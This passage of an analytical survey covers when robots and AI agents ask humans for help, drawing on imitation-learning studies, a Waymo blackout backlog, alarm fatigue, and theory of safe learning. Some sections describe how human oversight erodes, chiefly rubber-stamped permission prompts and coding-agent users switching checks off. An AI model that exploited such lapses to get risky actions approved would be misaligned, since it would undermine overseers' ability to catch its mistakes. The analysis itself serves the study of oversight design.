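2. Train a value network to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it continues. The *risk* is 1 minus this estimate.
3. Ask for help if novelty is above its threshold or risk is above its threshold.
4. While the person is in control, compare the person's action with the robot's. Return control only if the two are close and the risk is below a second, lower threshold.
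5. After each episode, retrain the networks and recompute the thresholds.

Step 3 needs both tests because the risk network is reliable only in states similar to those it has trained on. In unfamiliar states, the novelty test triggers a request whatever the risk estimate is.

The person sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps, rather than choosing the thresholds directly. With that budget, the thresholds for asking are the 99th percentiles of the novelty and risk values in states the robot has visited. The threshold for returning control is the median risk, so the robot resumes only where its risk is lower than in half of those states. Each test has its own 1% allowance, so together they can trigger requests on up to about 2% of steps. In the main simulation, the novelty test triggered switches on 1.15% of steps and the risk test on 0.79%.

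#### Simulation and cable routing

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. A person using a keyboard gave 30 demonstrations, then supervised 10,000 steps of training. The table also includes a method in which the person watches constantly and decides when to step in, and two versions of ThriftyDAgger, each with one test removed.

| Method | Interventions in training | Steps the person controlled | Success alone | Success with help |
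|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| Person decides | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |
| Without the novelty test | 60 | 2,555 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
| Without the risk test | 87 | 936 | 49% | 18 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the most successful robot, and removing either test lowered its success rate. But the person controlled the robot for 42% of the training steps, because each intervention lasted about 49 steps on average. The budget limited how often the robot asked, but not how long the person worked. ThriftyDAgger also gave the robot far more human actions to learn from than the other methods did, which may explain part of the robot's success.

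In a second simulation, of block stacking, the robot succeeded alone in 52% of attempts, compared with 56% when the person decided when to intervene.

Hoque and colleagues also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. After 1,500 training steps, it succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 when the person decided when to intervene, a difference that could be due to chance. With help available, both robots succeeded every time and had six interventions in total, but the person performed 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with the other method.

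#### Ten people and three robots

The most direct evidence about attention comes from a study in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Between the robots' requests for help, they played a card game that required remembering the positions of matching pictures. A chime announced each request, and robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. In a separate condition, the participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game.

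| Method | Interventions | Steps the person controlled | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 |
| Person decides | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more card pairs. Participants rated SafeDAgger and constant watching as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They felt SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in very similar states.

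The comparison partly reflects how the researchers set the thresholds. They took SafeDAgger's threshold from its original paper, and it marked about 20% of states as unsafe, whereas they based ThriftyDAgger's on a 1% budget. SafeDAgger might have been less tiresome with a higher threshold. Each condition also lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, which is too short to show how people would respond after a whole day of requests.

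### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one fact it needs to finish its task. In each period, an agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also send the person a question and continue searching or working until the answer arrives. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question.

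The fact is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this probability starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% after one to five failures.

#### Two thresholds on failed searches

For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it should ask, and the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for an answer.

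Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer and 0.1 for each search, and the person is available half the time. A successful search then avoids the penalties for an answer and an average wait of two periods, which total 3. After four failed searches, the expected reduction in penalties from another search is 3 × 0.043 = 0.13, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for searching. After five, it is 0.07, so the agent should stop searching.

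The threshold for asking also depends on how disruptive it is to notify the person:

| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

The penalty for notifying the person doesn't affect the other threshold, because the agent has already interrupted them by then. When the penalty is small, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. When it is very large, the agent searches more times before asking than it would while waiting for an answer.

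#### Why more independent work can bring earlier requests

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do. Suppose the costs are as before, notifying the person costs 1, the records contain the fact half the time, and a single search is certain to find it if it is there. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer with probability 0.5.

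Now suppose the agent also has one period of work that doesn't need the fact. It should ask immediately, because searching would delay that work, but the agent can do it while the person answers. Half the time, the person is available and answers. Otherwise, the agent searches, and it still needs an answer if the search fails. The probability that the person has to answer rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

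Letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves can also increase the number of answers while lowering the total cost. A high request rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is over-asking.

#### Which question to answer first

Agents that consider only their own task tend to ask too often, because they ignore the delay they cause other agents. The person also cannot give each question a fixed priority. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact is probably not there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, since a successful search would leave the person free for the third task.

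In simulations, Wang and colleagues compared a policy under which agents ignored one another with one that accounted for how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. The second policy reduced total cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. They then tested language-model agents that chose suppliers, with a script standing in for the person who answered questions. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the coordinated agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks instead of 4.0. Their costs were 11% lower on average, but the test covered only ten sets and the results varied widely.

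In the model, the agents' searches are independent, so one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But a shared cause can make every agent uncertain at once.

### A thousand questions with the same cause

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It adds that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog, and that delayed responses contributed to congestion.

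According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and operators took longer to answer. Waymo's cars wait until an operator responds, so some stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

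Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone had to retrieve it. Not all the stops involved dark traffic signals, and some came from ordinary congestion, so the figure doesn't show how many requests were needless.

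Staffing for average demand fails in such an event. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every two hours, at unrelated times, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Operators then receive about 400 requests an hour, rarely more than 440, and five operators can answer 600. If a power cut leads each car to send four requests an hour, 3,200 arrive and the backlog grows by 2,600 every hour. (Waymo has not published its staffing. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026.)

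The backlog also affected people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency notes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

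LazyDAgger assumes that a robot can pause while it waits for a supervisor. But a car that stops at an intersection to wait for an answer may block the road and cause the kind of harm the request was meant to prevent.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and found that they worked during smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Because the requests share a cause, marking the region can replace hundreds of separate answers. It also means fewer human checks, including at intersections where something besides the signal is wrong.

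### Alarm fatigue

Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, however many the person has already given. Hospitals have long experience of this assumption failing. Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or another measurement crosses a threshold. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, warn that staff may miss a life-threatening event among so many alarms.

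Estimates of the number of clinical alarms and the share that are false differ widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which 15.3% were false and 70.8% were valid.

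Part of the difference probably comes from how each study defines a false alarm. An alarm can report a real drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds and requires no action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites an estimate that about 70% of alarms in adult intensive care add nothing to nurses' work. An agent's request can be needless in the same way if the agent is uncertain but the answer would change nothing.

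The interviews in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* show how nurses adapt. One nurse said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days, they would silence it without checking. Another described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. Nobody noticed in time because someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but did not recover as well as hoped. The interviews can't show how often this happens, but they show that staff may silence an alarm that later matters.

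### Approval habits

Coding agents send their users a similar stream of requests. They ask for permission before running certain commands, and the user can usually answer only yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If under 2% of requests concern a real problem, as in the example of 10,000 steps, a perfectly attentive person would approve more than 98%. Someone who approved everything without reading would have almost the same record. To tell the two apart, a tester has to plant a request that the person should reject.

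Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to approve or reject permission prompts. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

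The decline fits the idea that people stop reading, but testers missed about 83% even at the start, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They may also have been less careful because none of their own code was at risk in the test environment. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with its automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

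Users also avoid the prompts altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

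Some of this may be justified trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. More experienced users may know which tasks are safe. But a rule that allows all Python commands also allows dangerous ones.

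### From over-asking to under-supervision

A request prevents a mistake only if the agent makes it and the person then notices the problem:

share of mistakes caught = P(agent asks) × P(person notices)

Lowering the threshold makes the agent more likely to ask when it needs help, but it can make the person less likely to notice the problem. Suppose people notice 17% of problems in their first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. We can then compare the trigger from the first example with a stricter one that catches only 70% of the steps that need help but raises false alarms on just 0.4% of the others.

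| | Sensitive trigger | Stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in 10,000 steps | 509 | 47 |
| Needed requests, out of 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Share of problems the person notices | 6% | 17% |
| Mistakes caught | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The stricter trigger misses more of the steps that need help, yet the person catches twice as many mistakes with it. In an evaluation with a program as the supervisor, the sensitive trigger would look better, with 9.5 mistakes caught compared with 7, because a program's accuracy does not decline between the first request and the five-hundredth.

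If the user responds to 509 requests by switching off the checks, the agent never asks again, and over-asking has led to under-asking. If the user leaves the checks on but carelessly approves everything, the log still shows a human decision for each risky action. An agent that learns from those decisions will also treat each approval as evidence that the action was right.

Even the stricter trigger leaves almost nine of the ten mistakes uncaught at these rates of attention. Raising the threshold further wouldn't help much, because the person would still miss most of the problems in the few remaining requests. The form of the request may matter more. ThriftyDAgger's supervisors had to take control and perform the task, which required looking at the scene, whereas a person can answer a permission prompt with one click. Users also reject plans more readily, which suggests that they examine some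 requests more closely than others, although people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

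## What theory can and cannot guarantee

An agent that asks for help less often as it learns makes less work for its supervisor, but every step it takes alone carries some risk. If each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Handing half of the steps, chosen at random, to a perfect supervisor raises this only to 61%. For the whole run to be 99% safe, the risk per step must be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

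Most guarantees in learning theory concern the average regret per step, which can shrink towards zero even as the probability of disaster approaches 1. The table shows the chance of surviving T steps when the risk per step depends on T.

| Risk per step | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/(T√T) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

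The risk per step approaches zero in all three rows, but the total risk approaches zero only in the last. Whether any rule can achieve this while keeping requests for help rare depends on what the agent may assume about the world and the supervisor.

### Answering only when certain

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a strict standard called KWIK. A KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time and must either predict each output to within ε or reply "I don't know", in which case it sees the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if even one prediction is inaccurate. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit even if an adversary picks the inputs.

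A simple rule meets this standard when the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and the answers contain no noise. The learner predicts when all remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks and crosses out every hypothesis the answer contradicts. Each request removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of |H| hypotheses leads to at most |H| − 1 requests.

Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 90 ways to assign these roles, so the learner needs at most 89 answers to predict whether a fight will break out in any of the 1,024 possible groups. The learner works like an ensemble with one member for each possible assignment and a disagreement threshold of zero. An agent that asks when its five neural networks disagree follows the same logic but lacks the guarantee, because the five may all be wrong.

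Noise makes certainty more expensive. To estimate a probability to within ε, the learner needs

(1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

observations. The robot beside the hole would need 738 to know its chance of falling to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

Refusing to make any mistakes can also make the number of requests grow exponentially. Suppose a machine is safe only when certain switches are on, and the learner doesn't know which of the n switches matter. A learner that guesses "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) requests. With 40 switches, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million requests. The mistakes all involve calling a safe machine unsafe, which may do little harm. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where a mistake has an infinite penalty and abstaining has a finite one,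 and mentions a later version of KWIK that permits a fixed number of mistakes.

### A variance threshold with a proof

The theorem closest to a variance threshold comes from Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*. Their KWIK learner predicts a quantity that is an exact linear function of n known features. It summarises its data in a matrix

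Q = (I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where the xᵢ are the feature vectors it has asked about, each of length at most 1. It replies "I don't know" when the length of the vector Qx, written ‖Qx‖, is at least a threshold α.

If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, Q is the posterior covariance in Bayesian linear regression, and the posterior variance of the prediction is xᵀQx. The two measures constrain each other:

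‖Qx‖² ≤ xᵀQx ≤ ‖Qx‖

With the same data, an agent that acts only when the variance is below α² is therefore at least as cautious as this learner.

The sum of the diagonal entries of Q starts at n, stays positive, and falls by at least α²/2 with each request, so the agent makes fewer than 2n/α² requests. With ten features and α = 0.1, that is fewer than 2,000. The same argument gives a limit of 2n/τ² for an agent that asks when the variance exceeds τ. But accuracy requires a small α, and for small errors, halving the permitted error multiplies the limit by about 16.

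None of this carries over directly to RCMP or similar methods. A deep network's features change as it learns, and its training targets include its own estimates. A supervisor who names an action also doesn't reveal the action's value, whereas the learner in Walsh and colleagues' work receives a noisy version of the number it is trying to predict.

### Why an agent that rarely asks can fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that learns only from the supervisor's choices. At each step t it sees an input x_t and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns the supervisor's action and takes it. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of surviving the whole run, so regret is

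R = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

where π is the supervisor's policy and y_t is the action that the agent takes or the supervisor takes for it. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

To use an answer in more than one state, the agent needs some link between states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

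|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side compares, in situation x, the action the supervisor would choose in x with the action the supervisor would choose in x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. With L = 0.5, using the supervisor's action from a situation 0.02 away adds at most 0.01 to the risk. That increase is tolerable once, but over 1,000 such steps the chance of survival could fall to 0.004%.

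Even with this assumption, an agent whose share of requests approaches zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues use inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divide that range into f equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and becomes riskier towards the middle, where its risk reaches L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't use an answer from one section to learn which action is safe in the next. An agent that makes far fewer than f requests has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those.

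The proof needs more sections than requests, but few enough that the risk in each still adds up over the run. For g requests in T steps, about √(gT) sections works. With 100 requests in a million steps and L = 1, there are 10,000 sections, and no wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. But the agent acts wrongly on about 495,000 steps at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving is about 4 in a million, while the supervisor would certainly have survived.

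As T grows, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for every rule whose number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance, so better calibration can't prevent it. A variance threshold looks especially weak here. In the middle of a section where the agent has never asked, an action's payoff is either 1 or 0.99995, with equal probability. The posterior variance is below one billionth, so a threshold of 0.1 would never trigger a request.

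### When requests and disasters can both become rare

The agent fails in this example because the supervisor's policy can follow any pattern of safe actions. The positive result of Plaut and colleagues requires the policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two actions in every possible way. Rules such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than c" have a VC dimension of 1, because any such rule that brakes for the farther of two obstacles also brakes for the nearer. In the example with sections, the VC dimension is f, which grows without limit.

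A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs contain enough randomness that they can't concentrate heavily in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. The braking rule doesn't meet this stricter condition, because the adversary can keep placing the next obstacle in the gap where the answer is still unknown.

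The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a check for unfamiliar states:

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and give each an equal weight.
2. At each step, ask with a small fixed probability. Use the answer to lower the weights of the policies that disagree with it.
3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest stored state in which the supervisor chose that same action. If it is farther away than a cut-off r, ask and store the answer.
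5. If it is within r, take the proposed action.

Step 4 counts only answers that support the proposed action. Suppose r is 0.1 and the agent proposes to brake. The supervisor accelerated in a stored state 0.02 away, and the nearest state in which the supervisor braked is 0.3 away. The agent asks, although a novelty detector would probably rate the situation as familiar.

The check limits the damage from each mistake, and the learning part limits the number of mistakes. The agent acts alone only if the supervisor chose the same action in a state within distance r of the current one, so by local generalization a mistake adds at most Lr to the risk. The difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences between their factors, so regret is at most the number of mistakes times Lr.

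The proof must also show that the check doesn't produce too many requests. The limit on mistakes covers requests made when the proposed action was wrong. When the proposed action was right, any two requests with the same action must come from states more than r apart, because otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later request unnecessary. Only a limited number of such states fit into a bounded space.

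For inputs with one dimension and L = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives these figures:

| Steps in the run | Mistakes | Largest added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The longer run has more mistakes but less total risk, because the agent uses a smaller cut-off from the start. The designer therefore has to consider the length of the run when choosing the cut-off. A fixed variance threshold, such as RCMP's 0.11, does not depend on how long the agent will operate.

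Variance could replace distance in this algorithm if it rose reliably as the agent moved away from stored answers. Diaz-Bone and colleagues designed their wave prior to behave this way. In the ideal case, a single exact observation reduces the variance to 10% of its prior value or less only within about 0.32 length scales, so a threshold at 10% would act as a distance cut-off. But the agent's own attempts also lower the variance of an action, whereas the proof counts only the supervisor's choices. Ordinary ensembles can also have low variance far from any data.

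The assumption of local generalization can't simply be dropped. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the supervisor's policy is fatal, no algorithm succeeds in general, even with a finite VC dimension and random inputs.

### Mistakes that change every later state

The model so far compares the agent and the supervisor on the same inputs. But a robot that takes a wrong turn then meets different states than the supervisor would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes, the standard model in which each action affects the next state. The agent can face infinitely many states, some mistakes are irreversible, and nobody resets it.

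The agent's reward along its own path is compared with the supervisor's reward along the supervisor's path. If both were measured on the agent's path, an agent in Kosoy's trap would appear to be doing fine, because every action there earns 0.

Local generalization now also applies to transitions between states. If the agent borrows the supervisor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most L times the distance. We can treat each such change as a small chance of leaving the supervisor's course. An agent that leaves may lose all later reward, which is at most T when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the chance of leaving during the whole run is 0.1%, the expected loss is therefore at most about 0.1% of T, however bad the consequences. This means that an algorithm that makes the total chance of catastrophe approach zero also makes the average regret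 per step approach zero, without modification.

Both regret and requests grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The share of steps on which the agent asks then falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is extremely slow when n is large:

| Dimensions | Request rate over 1 million steps | Steps needed for a 10% request rate |
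|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs stored answers throughout the space. At a spacing of 0.1, ten points cover a line of length 1 and 100 cover a square, but a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions, n, is large. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could improve the bounds.

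### Bayesian agents

A Bayesian agent can transfer knowledge without measuring distances, because each observation changes its beliefs about whole worlds. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows that Bayesian prediction can meet the KWIK standard, with bounds that match the best known at the time.

#### Finitely many hypotheses

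Kosoy's agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the supervisor behaves. The supervisor must never enter a trap, and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability in every state.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under it for a stretch of steps. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below η. Before each action, it asks for help if even one remaining hypothesis implies that the supervisor would never take that action here.

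This rule can trigger a request where a variance threshold would not. Suppose an action is worth 1 with 98% probability, and −1 under a single hypothesis with 2% probability. The variance is 0.078, so an agent with a variance threshold of 0.1 acts without asking. Kosoy's agent asks if η is below 2% and the supervisor would avoid the action under that hypothesis. A higher η reduces requests but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis.

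This agent can outperform its supervisor, unlike the agent of Plaut and colleagues. If the supervisor takes the best action even occasionally, the agent learns that the action is safe and can then take it every time. Regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The number of requests grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

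Both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, the regret bound stays above 1 until the horizon exceeds about a million steps, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out. This calculation omits the other factors, most of which make the bound worse.

#### Pessimism over infinitely many worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, large enough to contain every computable one. The agent ranks the worlds by how probable it believes they are and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those worlds, much as the agents in *Learning to Be Cautious* plan for their worst reward models.

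To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world and one model of the supervisor from its beliefs and calculates what the supervisor's policy would earn in that world. It asks if this exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. So requests depend on how much the supervisor might improve the outcome, as in value-of-information calculations. A wide spread of values isn't enough to trigger a request.

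Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the supervisor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They give no bound for any finite time. They also prove a safety result about any event E that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

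where w is the prior probability of the true world. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop once E happens. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a β of 0.99999 gives a 99% guarantee, while a β of 0.95 gives none.

The proof depends on that copy. Until E happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the true world, so no data can be evidence against it. If β is high enough, the copy always stays among the worlds the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers another plan or asks for help.

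This works even for disasters that nobody thought to describe. But it discourages good novelties just as much, and it doesn't prevent the supervisor from causing E. The agent is also intractable, because it has to plan across an enormous set of worlds.

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs | A learnable class containing the supervisor's policy, and exact distances | A finite list containing the true world and supervisor | An infinite list of worlds and one of policies, containing the true ones |
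| The supervisor must | Follow a fixed policy | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally | Follow a policy on the list |
| Performance approaches | The supervisor's | The best possible | The supervisor's or better |
| Main obstacle | Many dimensions | Many hypotheses | Intractable computation |

### Where the assumptions meet practice

All of these guarantees require the truth to be among the possibilities the agent considers. If it isn't, all the hypotheses left on a KWIK learner's list may agree on a wrong answer. The learner discovers the problem only if later answers eliminate the whole list. Li and colleagues left open how to remove this assumption. The robot in the off-switch game has the same weakness when its prior excludes what the person wants. A longer list of possibilities is less likely to omit the truth, but it can require more requests or computation.

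Measuring the distance between inputs raises a different problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, local generalization may fail when the encoding records size on an ordinary scale. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart, but designing it requires knowing that the difference matters.

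The moved coin in CoinRun shows how large L might have to be. Suppose moving the coin changes the image by a distance of only 0.01, and the old action becomes fatal in a more dangerous version of the game. L must then be at least 100, which raises the total added risk in the million-step example from 1% to 100%. The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding, but it needs correct distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The anomaly detectors tested on CoinRun were far from perfect.

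The theorems also assume that the supervisor answers before the agent has to act. Waymo's cars had to wait at intersections where the traffic lights were out when too many of them asked for help at once. None of the bounds covers the harm done while waiting.

People also don't follow one fixed policy. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) gives bounds on both regret and requests when the expert's answers are noisy, and extends the method to several experts. However, the noise has to follow a fixed model, which would not describe a person who makes more mistakes as requests accumulate. The bounds also concern ordinary regret, so they don't guarantee that the total risk of catastrophe approaches zero.

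A single lapse by the supervisor can mislead Kosoy's agent. Suppose the supervisor once takes a route past a hole, with a 25% chance of falling in, and gets through. The agent eliminates every hypothesis under which a supervisor would never take that route. It may then treat the route as safe, and it won't ask again there.

Zero regret means only that the agent is as safe as its supervisor. If the supervisor is 99.9% safe at each step, an agent that matches it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a safety failure. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no supervisor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

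## Language-model agents that decide when to ask

An agent built on a language model usually has no action values, so it has no posterior variance to compare with a threshold. It also lacks the list of hypotheses or the measure of distance that the theorems require. It generates text, some of which runs commands or edits files, and it asks for help by writing a question or calling a tool that sends one. Its designers need another signal of when it should ask.

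### What replaces posterior variance

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest signs of uncertainty are high entropy, which means the probability is spread over many tokens, and a small margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Both take almost no extra computation to measure, but they also reflect uncertainty about wording. For example, a model can give similar probabilities to "Paris" and "The" as the first word of an answer when both would lead to Paris.

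Comparing several answers to the same question avoids some of this. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong, so comparing the answers would have revealed the problem. But sampled answers, like the members of an ensemble, can all agree on a wrong answer. When the same researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. If it had answered 2 every time, comparing the answers would not have revealed the error.

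The model can also judge its own answer. In the method known as P(True), it reads a question and a proposed answer, and the designer compares its scores for the next tokens "True" and "False". If z is the first score minus the second, the probability that the answer is correct is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Terven and colleagues calibrate this probability by replacing z with αz + β and fitting α and β to questions with known answers. If the difference z is 2, the raw probability is 0.88, and calibration with α = 0.5 and β = −0.5 lowers it to 0.62. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is simpler, but research they review found that stated confidence is often too high. A designer can also train a separate predictor on past attempts labeled by whether they succeeded.

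None of these signals reliably separates a lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the request. Suppose a user asks a database agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". If half of the agent's sampled queries use a limit of 20 seconds and half use 25, they disagree because the request is ambiguous. If they all use 25, the agent appears certain about a limit the user never specified.

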